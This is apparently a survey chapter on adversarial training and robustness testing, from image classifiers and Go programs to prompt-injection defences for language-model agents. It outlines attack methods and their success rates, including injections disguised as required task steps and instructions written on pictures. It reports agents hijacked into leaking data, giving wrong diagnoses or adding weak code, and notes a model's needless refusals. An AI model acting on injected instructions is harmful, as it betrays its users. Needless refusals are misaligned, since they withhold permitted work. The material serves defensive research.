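Counting clusters of successful attacks avoids rewarding prompts that don't work. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) counted these clusters in sets of 1,024 prompts, then trained a model on each set and attacked it with the other sets. The table shows four of the sets. The Stable-GFlowNet method is the paper's improved version of the GFlowNet, Jailbreak-R1 uses reinforcement learning, and Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of styles and topics.

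| Source of training prompts | Clusters of successful attacks | Prompts that worked before training | GFlowNet success after training | Stable-GFlowNet success after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 0.03% | 0.75% |

The set with the most clusters gave the best protection, but the GFlowNet's set, which had the fewest, gave better protection than Jailbreak-R1's or Rainbow Teaming's, even against Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. This may be partly because the two GFlowNet methods find similar attacks. Jailbreak-R1's low success rate probably matters too. Nearly every successful prompt in its set formed its own cluster, but more than 90% of the prompts in the set had failed. Like the comparison of effective and ineffective diffusion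 prompts, this suggests that a varied set is of limited use if few of its prompts succeed.

The number of clusters also depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as one attack. Kwon and colleagues set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.7. With a stricter threshold, the count for their own method rises steeply, while the counts for most of the other methods soon level off. The figure of 134 therefore depends partly on the threshold, and comparing it with another paper's cluster count would mean little.

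Embedding diversity is useful mainly as a warning that the attacker is repeating itself. If the average distance between embeddings is close to zero, more examples won't help. A high value is weak evidence of coverage, because the embedding model groups prompts by meaning, and prompts with different meanings can exploit the same weakness. Kwon and colleagues measured coverage more directly by training a copy of the model on one set of attacks and measuring how many attacks from another set still worked. This takes a training run for each set, and it can only reveal gaps that one of the available attack methods can find.

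## Tests against attacks left out of training

The most direct way to check coverage is to test the trained model on attacks left out of training. These attacks may change the input in a new way, such as rotating a photograph when the training attacks only altered pixel values. Or they may use a new method to find the same kind of change. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that adversarial training protects much better against new search methods than against new kinds of change, provided that the search used in training was strong.

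### New kinds of change to an image

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and one that makes larger changes to fewer values. The second attack's changes could total at most 2,000, compared with 12,288 for the first (4 for each of 3,072 values). When the attacker chose between small pixel changes and a slight rotation or shift of the picture, accuracy was 8.7%.

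Training on both kinds of pixel change raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.1%. A network trained only on the concentrated changes reached 66.2% against those changes alone, so the combined network lost about five points by training on both kinds. The defender also has to run one attack search for each kind of change, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

Protecting a classifier against one kind of attack may unavoidably weaken its protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh describe an artificial task in which each input has one strong feature that usually reveals the label and many weak features that are each only slightly informative. An attacker who can shift every feature by a tiny amount can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, while an attacker who can make one large change can reverse the strong feature but not the weak ones. A classifier has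 to rely on one or the other, and they prove that its average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The combined network did much better than that on real photographs, so the conflict is evidently less severe there.

Training a network on two kinds of change doesn't fully protect it against combinations of them. A network trained on pixel changes and rotations classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to pick one kind for each image. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

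Training on one type of attack can make a network more vulnerable to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training on strong elastic attacks, which warp the picture, generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks and reduced it against the other four types. The researchers could detect this only because they tested each attack at several sizes. If a test uses only one size and the attack is weak, protection can seem to carry over when it doesn't.

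In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark from six attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. These include warping, artificial fog and snow, and changes to the compressed form of the image. For each attack $A$, a model $M$ gets the score

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

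where $\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack at size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that a standard network reached after training on that same attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the model resists an unseen attack about as well as a model trained on it. The table shows some of the results. "Total size" limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the change, and a norm of 2,400 is about 6 per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

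| Changes used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against the training attack | Mean score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.7% | – | 14.0 |
| Each value, up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Each value, up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Total size, up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the limit on how much each pixel value can change from 4 to 32 improved protection against the training attack but weakened it against unseen attacks. A defender who tested only the training attack would therefore pick the model that does worse against unseen ones. Training on attacks that limit the total size of the change did best, but its score of 50.7 is only about half of what training on each unseen attack would give. Adding attacks that limit the change to each pixel doubled the computation and raised the best score to 50.9.

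AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, gave some protection without any search for attacks. It raised a standard network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training gave much more protection, but AugMix takes almost no computation in comparison.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid listing kinds of change at all. Their attack space contains every image that looks nearly the same as the original, whatever the attacker did to it. To measure how similar two images look, they pass both through a neural network and compare its internal activations $\phi$:

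$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

One classifier was trained on the most damaging images within a set distance of the originals, using a measure of distance that agreed well with the judgements of people paid to compare attacked and original pictures. In the test, the attacker could use whichever of five kinds of change worked best on each image, and training had used none of the five. The classifier got 32.5% of the images right, compared with 12.3% after training on changes limited in total size and 0.5% after training on changes limited at each pixel value.

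This is a good result, but the five attacks were not entirely new to the classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two of them with their perceptual attack and found that nearly every image vulnerable to either was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so training against it probably covered many of the changes those two make. The attack space leaves out changes that people notice, such as a sticker on a road sign. The experiment shows that a defender can cover several kinds of change by choosing a broad enough space, but it doesn't show that training protects against changes outside that space.

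### New searches for a familiar change

Bhagoji and colleagues, whose early image attacks estimated gradients from queries, also ran those attacks against adversarially trained networks. Training and test used the same limit on changes to each pixel value, so the test attacks differed from the training attacks only in how hard the attacker searched. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Its middle column shows the more successful of the two query-saving methods they tried.

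| Images and training attack | One-step search | Many steps, about 8,000 queries | Many steps, over 61,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits, one step | 2.8 | 50.7 | 76.5 |
| Digits, one step, plus images made on other networks | 6.2 | 51.0 | 96.4 |
| Digits, 40 steps | 7.5 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 8.5 | 98.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, one step, plus images made on other networks | 12.2 | 90.8 | 100 |
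| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 47.5 | 51.3 | 54.6 |

One-step training protected networks well against one-step attacks but hardly at all against longer ones. Attackers fooled every network trained this way more than 70% of the time when they could make over 61,000 queries per image. With 8,000 queries, they fooled the digit networks about half the time. Training on 40-step attacks held the attackers' success rate to 11.6% at the higher query limit. On CIFAR-10 photographs, ten-step training limited their success rate to about 55%, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 79.1%, compared with about 92% for the one-step networks.

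The same attacks with true gradients succeeded about as often, so withholding the gradients gave these networks almost no protection. In one experiment, Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on attack examples found by gradient searches for three kinds of pixel change. The classifier resisted further gradient attacks well, but attacks that used only its outputs were more effective, cutting its accuracy to about 52%.

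Part of the explanation is that the classifier had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so brightening them slightly doesn't change the output, and the gradient there is zero. A zero gradient gives a gradient search no direction to move in, but a search that tries a larger change and queries the model can cross the threshold. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks as one possible remedy, though a computationally demanding one. Query-based training examples may therefore be worth generating even when the defender has the weights.

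Newer networks are more robust. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested ImageNet classifiers against more than a dozen attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4. Most were transfer attacks, in which the attacker uses a surrogate network to alter an image and then sends it to the victim network. Two others, TREMBA and BASES, use a surrogate but also adjust the image based on the victim's outputs. The best attacks fooled an ordinary network 80% to 90% of the time, but none fooled an adversarially trained network of the same design more than 17% of the time. The most successful attack on the adversarially trained network was Square, which uses only queries, changing randomly placed squares of the image and keeping the changes that help.

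Against Swin-L, a much larger network with stronger adversarial training, Square succeeded 8.7% of the time and the other attacks less than 2%, but AutoAttack, a standard test that uses the model's weights, succeeded 26% of the time. These attacks were only mildly "unseen", because they used new search methods to find the same kind of change that the defenders had trained on.

The low success rates also partly reflect a poor choice of surrogate. The attackers had prepared their images on ordinary networks, whose weaknesses differ from those of adversarially trained ones. When Djilani and colleagues added adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above Square's. The success rate of another attack, GHOST, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Suya and colleagues had found the same pattern years earlier. Publishing a robust network therefore also gives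 attackers a better surrogate.

A network that does well against attacks with full access to it can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The network that ranked second against AutoAttack combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks worked better against it than against older networks with plain adversarial training, probably because images made on ordinary surrogates fooled the ordinary network inside it.

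### SecPO's loss

For language models, a new search and a new kind of change are harder to tell apart. An injected instruction has no natural size limit, so the formal attack space is all the text that fits into the data. The search determines which small part of that space is used in training. SecPO, from Chen and colleagues, has the most extensive held-out tests for prompt injection. It also changes the training loss, and the tests show how much each change contributed.

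Each training case has a clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$ and the same input with an injection, $x_{\text{inj}}$. The good answer $y_w$ is what the original model writes for the clean input. The bad answer $y_l$ is what it writes when it carries out the injected instruction. Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence, was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}\right]\right)$$

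Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_0$ those of the original model, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first logarithm measures the preference of the model in training for the good answer, and the second measures that of the original model. The loss is small when the first is well above the second.

The original model is a poor standard of comparison because it tends to follow injections. Chen and colleagues replace it with a hypothetical ideal model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves like the original. Given injected data, the ideal model would answer as the original answers clean data. The defender has both the original model and the clean data, so they can calculate the ideal model's probabilities without building it. The only change to the formula is that $\pi_0$ is given $x_{\text{clean}}$ instead of $x_{\text{inj}}$.

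Suppose, for illustration, that the original model's log-ratio of good to bad answer is $+200$ on clean data and $-100$ on injected data, and that the model in training has reached 0, meaning it prefers neither answer. Under DPO, the bracket is 100 and the loss is about 0.00005, so training has almost stopped on this case. Under the new loss, the bracket is $-200$ and the loss is 20, so training continues to push the model towards the good answer.

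For any single case, DPO and the new loss push the weights in the same direction, but the new loss gives more weight to cases where the injection changed the original model's preference most. In training runs with template injections, the log-probability of the bad answers fell to about $-400$ with DPO and $-700$ with the new loss. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising the new loss is equivalent to rewarding secure answers while staying close to the ideal model. They acknowledge that their fixed labels may not satisfy the assumption about how preference labels arise, so the experiments are better evidence for the loss than the proof is.

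### Three held-out attacks on SecPO

The two SecPO models are Llama-3.1-8B, trained online, and Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the stored injections. The training search was PAIR, and Chen and colleagues held out three attacks:

- Genetic, the search that Nasr and colleagues used to break published defences, keeps several groups of candidate injections and has a language model write new ones from the best.
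- TAP has a language model branch out from promising candidates and drop the weak ones.
- PISmith trains its own attacker model by reinforcement learning against each defended model.

Genetic and TAP had up to 800 tries per case, and PISmith had 10 after its training. The test cases came from SEP, a collection of tasks with planted instructions, and each adaptive attack ran on 1,024 of them. Each planted instruction comes with a word that should appear in the reply only if the model obeyed. Checking for that word alone is unreliable because it can occur inside another word, as "cat" does in "indicate". A manual check of 1,024 replies found 67 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore also required nine yes votes from three judge models, which removed all 67.

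The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Stored" refers to six simple injection templates that don't adapt to the model.

| Model and attack | Undefended | Templates, DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, new loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, stored | 98.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 8B, Genetic | 100 | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 8B, TAP | 100 | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
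| Llama 8B, PISmith | 98.7 | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 27B, stored | 98.9 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 27B, Genetic | 100 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 27B, TAP | 100 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 27B, PISmith | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Meta-SecAlign does slightly better on the stored injections than the model trained on searched injections with the same loss. But against the Genetic attack on the 8-billion-parameter model, it failed three times as often, so a defender who tested only with stored injections would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better protected.

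Searched injections and the new loss both greatly reduced attack success. On the smaller model, searched injections cut Genetic's success from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it further to 12.3%. With 1,024 test cases, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues don't report how well a model trained with the new loss and template injections resists these three attacks, so it is unclear how much the loss could do without the search, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

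Genetic and TAP are mostly stronger versions of the training search, and only PISmith comes close to a new attack family. PISmith was the least successful of the three against both SecPO models. This may be because the training carries over to a new family of attacks. It may also be because PISmith uses reinforcement learning, which needs some early successes to learn from, and a well-defended model provides few. A PISmith attacker trained first on a less robust model would be a harder test.

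Chen and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model against two attacks that fall outside their main assumptions because they need information about the weights. One was GCG, a token search that follows gradients and is very different from PAIR. With searched injections in training, GCG succeeded 8.7% of the time under DPO and 5.8% under the new loss. The new loss did not help against the other attack, which imitates the markers between messages and succeeded 9.7% of the time under DPO and 10.6% under the new loss.

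### What the stored injections contribute

On the larger model, the comparison under DPO changes only the training injections, so it isolates the effect of the stored ones. Training on them reduced Genetic's success from 93.7% to 60.9% and TAP's from 90.1% to 46.5%. On the smaller model, with newly searched injections, the drop was roughly twice as large for Genetic and somewhat larger for TAP. This fits the expectation that injections found on another model are less useful, although the two models also differ in other ways. With the new loss, the difference between the two models almost disappears.

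The stored injections also improved SecOPD, a separate training method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues compared training with SecOPD's original simple injections to training with the stored ones, keeping the rest of the data the same. With the stored injections, Genetic's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%, while general ability hardly changed. The stored injections have therefore helped a model they were not made for under three different training losses, so their public release is useful to defenders who can't afford to run their own search.

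### Agents and images

Chen and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter model as an agent, which changed the domain as well as the attack. The table again gives attack success rates in per cent. DTaP is a set of 1,838 agent tasks with fixed injections. The last three rows are for instructions that an attacker writes on a picture and improves over up to 1,600 tries.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
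|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, fixed injections | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Genetic with 800 tries | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| AgentDyn, fixed injections | 22.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| DTaP, all tasks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |
| DTaP, injection close to the user's task | 58.8 | 55.1 | 12.3 |
| DTaP, several injections in one task | 51.2 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Picture: reveal private information | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
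| Picture: call a harmful tool | 96.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture: attack on OpenClaw agents | 80.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

The fall from 78.8% to 8.8% under adaptive attack is the most important of these results for anyone who runs an agent. The 8.8% is 7 of 80 cases (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). GPT-5.5, a far larger commercial model with its own defences, failed in 9 of the 80, and that difference is too small to show which model is more robust. All the AgentDojo runs on the 27-billion-parameter model also used a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request, so the figures don't show how well the trained model does without it. The attacker was a Gemini model, as in training, so its injections may have been worded like the ones the model was trained on.

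DTaP shows that fixed injections can be a hard test. Meta-SecAlign failed on nearly half of the ones in DTaP, though it had resisted almost all of those in AgentDojo. The hardest injections for every model were close to the user's own task. In one case, the user asked for a patient's diagnosis, and the injected instruction was to give a plausible but wrong one. SecPO gave the right diagnosis, while Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong one.

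The results for pictures are surprising, because the model had trained only on text injections. It may have learned to disregard instructions from any source marked as data, which can include images. Accuracy on ordinary questions about documents fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. However, the tests used only one attack method for pictures, and it still delivers written instructions. They don't cover pictures that influence the model without readable words.

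### Attacks that still succeed

Chen and colleagues read the 7 successful attacks on AgentDojo and the 140 on DTaP. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also added code with weak encryption. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

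More examples of the same kind may not be enough to fix this. The one training injection that Chen and colleagues print in full is also disguised as a required final check, so the training set already contained at least some attacks of this type. The task itself may be difficult, because an agent often has to take steps that the user didn't mention and that it learns about from the files it reads.

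They also report that the mean cost of a successful attack against SecPO was almost six times the $5.92 needed against Meta-SecAlign, and about forty times the cost against the undefended model. The median cost against SecPO was $13.20, which many attackers would pay to get into a company's email.

Chen and colleagues state that their defence assumes the software around the model correctly labels which text is trusted, and that it doesn't cover malicious users. They did all the SecPO training and testing with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Because adaptive testing was so expensive, they did not systematically check how sensitive the results are to the training settings. They also trained the model to disregard all instructions in the data, but many real tasks require following only those that fit the user's request, which remains an open problem.

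### Refusals and usefulness

A defense is of little use if the model can no longer do its job. After SecPO training, the larger model's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following rose from 88.9% to 89.1%, and the smaller model's rose from 46.9% to 47.5%. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plans in response to what it finds, the trained model completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended one. Meta-SecAlign completed 46, a difference too small to mean much.

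Some commercial models appear to sacrifice more usefulness for security. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.0, which had the lowest attack success rate on DTaP, at 2.2%. But it completed only 58.2% of the user's tasks there, compared with 74.5% for SecPO and 71.2% for GPT-5.5. On AgentDyn without any attack, it completed 42 of 60 tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 50. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and attribute many to needless refusals. The DTaP comparison is approximate because the models ran inside different agent software, which can affect both attack success and task completion.

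Adversarial training doesn't always help much. Chen and colleagues report that ARLAS, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker and an agent against each other, gained only about one percentage point on AgentDojo's fixed injections. They don't investigate why it did so much worse than SecPO.

Training against jailbreaks has reduced usefulness more than training against injections has, as shown by needless refusals after CHASE and distributional adversarial training. The difference probably comes from the correct responses in the training data. The correct response to a jailbreak is a refusal, and a model can learn to refuse too often. The correct response to an injection is the answer to the user's original question, so training doesn't reward refusing.

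## Repeated attack and retraining, in experiments and deployed systems

Chen and colleagues searched for attacks on the finished SecPO models but did not retrain the models on what they found. In practice, a defender would train on the successful attacks, and a persistent attacker would then search again. Researchers have studied many rounds of this exchange in the board game Go, where wins and losses are easy to count. AI companies run similar loops on their own products but publish much less about them.

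### Nine rounds in Go

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than people do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker had query access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights or gradients. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and queried the network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to capture large ring-shaped groups of KataGo's stones, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. People can learn to play this "cyclic" attack by hand, and can easily teach a novice to stop it.

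In December 2022, KataGo's developer started using positions typical of the attack as starting points for 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later for a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against successive retrained versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

They also ran nine rounds of their own, starting from the 2022 program. In each round, the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved program. The table shows how often attackers won. "Search steps" measures how far the program looks ahead before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64. The last column compares the computation used for the attacker with that used for the program.

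| Program attacked | Search steps | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, share of program's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Retrained by its developer, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
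| After nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |

In each round, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it stayed resistant to earlier attackers. But the next attacker usually found a way to beat it, and so did attackers that had never played against the intermediate versions.

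Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human player. The program had apparently learned to handle particular shapes but not the general danger. One non-cyclic attack, on the December 2023 version, tricked the program into giving away two stones and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

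Changing the network's design didn't remove the vulnerability either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games. They also mention ResTNet, a later hybrid of the two designs, which resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a plain convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

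The nine rounds made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the last row won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps, and more training had stopped helping. The attacker from the last round did better, but it and its predecessors had used 7,337 GPU-days of training, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker. The nine rounds also made the defender weaker at ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

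Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for attack methods that need less computation, which would give the defender a larger and more varied collection of attacks. Their collection was narrow because each attacker started from the previous one and all nine used cyclic attacks. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about repeated training within one attack family, but little about what the program would have learned from nine different families.

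### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested each of 12 published defences against a single new round of attack after the defence was finished. The defences fall into four groups: added instructions, training on attacks, separate detectors, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work from gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

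Three of the defences had trained the model on attack examples. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive search. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against both StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

The other groups did little better. Two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time when the search used no information about its design and 95% of the time when it did.

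People were still the best attackers in 2025. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. A defender who trains only on automated attacks may therefore miss some attacks that people would find.

These results are strong evidence against training on stored examples or on examples found by a weak search. They are much weaker evidence against repeated training, because none of the three trained defences had gone through several rounds of training against a strong search. Nasr and colleagues say that only training with an attack search inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

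They also set no limit on the attacker's computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day isn't secure. A company might still want a defence that forces every attacker to rent that cluster, but the study doesn't measure how many attackers would need one.

### Google's retraining of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks found against earlier models. The attacker's goal in the published tests is to make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number, while it reads an email or a calendar entry. The loop has three stages:

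1. Three automated searches look for injections that work. A language model then rewrites the successful ones into many thousands of variations.
2. Gemini answers the same requests with a warning added to its prompt, and a filter keeps the answers that ignore the injection and do the user's task.
3. Gemini trains on the attacked inputs paired with these answers, and also by reinforcement learning.

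In the test, the attacker has to write a single injection that works across 500 conversations it hasn't seen, each with different private information. Finding a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 stored attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% of the time on the new one. The researchers then ran the searches again. The query counts in the table show how many queries the attacker needed to find its best injection. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

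| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0: success | Queries | Gemini 2.5: success | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 2,700 | 53.6% | 2,160 |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 540 | 40.8% | 1,560 |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 12,519 | 4.2% | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 4,320 | 94.6% | 2,160 |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 16,740 | 59.6% | 12,480 |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 125,188 | 0% | – |

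On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Most of the gain was against beam search, which adds random tokens to the injection, rather than against TAP and actor-critic, which write readable text. On the calendar tool, TAP remained almost as successful as before and needed only half as many queries, so the training did little to make this attack harder. Shi and colleagues suspect that the new model's greater ability partly cancelled the benefit of training, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

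Adding a warning to the prompt, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, made a bigger difference in this case. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8% even with Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% with the retrained model. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share their private information, for instance with a travel agent.

Shi and colleagues are unusually open about failures, but they compare two generations of Gemini, which differ in far more than adversarial training. They don't report how much computation the training used, or any results for Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data. They acknowledge that the test used the same search methods as the training, so it can't show how the model handles a new family of attacks.

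### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster loop for a browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before committing to it. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

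When the attacker found a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and released both to all Atlas users. The company says that it hopes to make attacks steadily more difficult and costly, and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It gives no success rates before or after the update, no number of attempts, and no account of a second search against the new version, so readers cannot judge how well the process works.

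*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker, also called GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defenders. The attacker earned a reward for a valid attack, and each defender earned one for resisting and finishing its task. The attacker could query a defender a limited number of times before submitting its final attack. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run yet documented, but they don't give the amount in GPU-hours or dollars.

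In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rose as it discovered a method, fell as the defender learned to resist, and rose again with the next method. Meanwhile, the defender's resistance to attacks outside its training improved fairly steadily, and ended higher than when it trained against attackers that didn't learn. So the defender seems to have learned more than how to resist each method separately.

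The contrast with Go may come from the variety of opponents. In early trials with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues' attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the Go attackers kept using rings. With several defenders that had different strengths, the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. Many attacks found on one of nine defenders failed when the researchers replayed them against the other eight.

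OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. For one set of tests, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of the successful attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each type of task and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, but stronger attacks and attacks on new tasks clearly still succeeded some of the time.

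The model did much better in other tests. When GPT-Red ran a new search for attacks on GPT-5.6, in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a human-written collection, after a human reader corrected one scoring error. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which a user types into the chat. One class of these had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeded less than 10% of the time. According to the post, the model's general ability did not suffer and it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

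GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising in a simulation, it also successfully attacked a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and got an expensive item for 50 cents.

But GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, and neither account reports retraining GPT-Red against the finished model. The corresponding test in Go would pit a newly retrained program against the previous round's attacker, which the program usually beat. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-Red could still adjust its wording to GPT-5.6's replies. Still, the result below 4% doesn't show how well a retrained GPT-Red would do. The figure is also an average over attempts, so the chance that at least one of many attempts works could be considerably higher.

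### How the number of attempts changes the result

Repeated attempts made attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The model therefore seems to resist repeated attempts in some scenarios and fail fairly soon in others. A company could accurately say that the model stops about 95% of single attempts, or that the model fails in most scenarios within 100 attempts.

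Anthropic reported that when an attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, 13.8% of individual attacks worked against a browser agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 8.0% against one using Claude Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards around the models cut these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, so they reduced Sonnet's rate by more than switching to Opus alone would have. None of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training.

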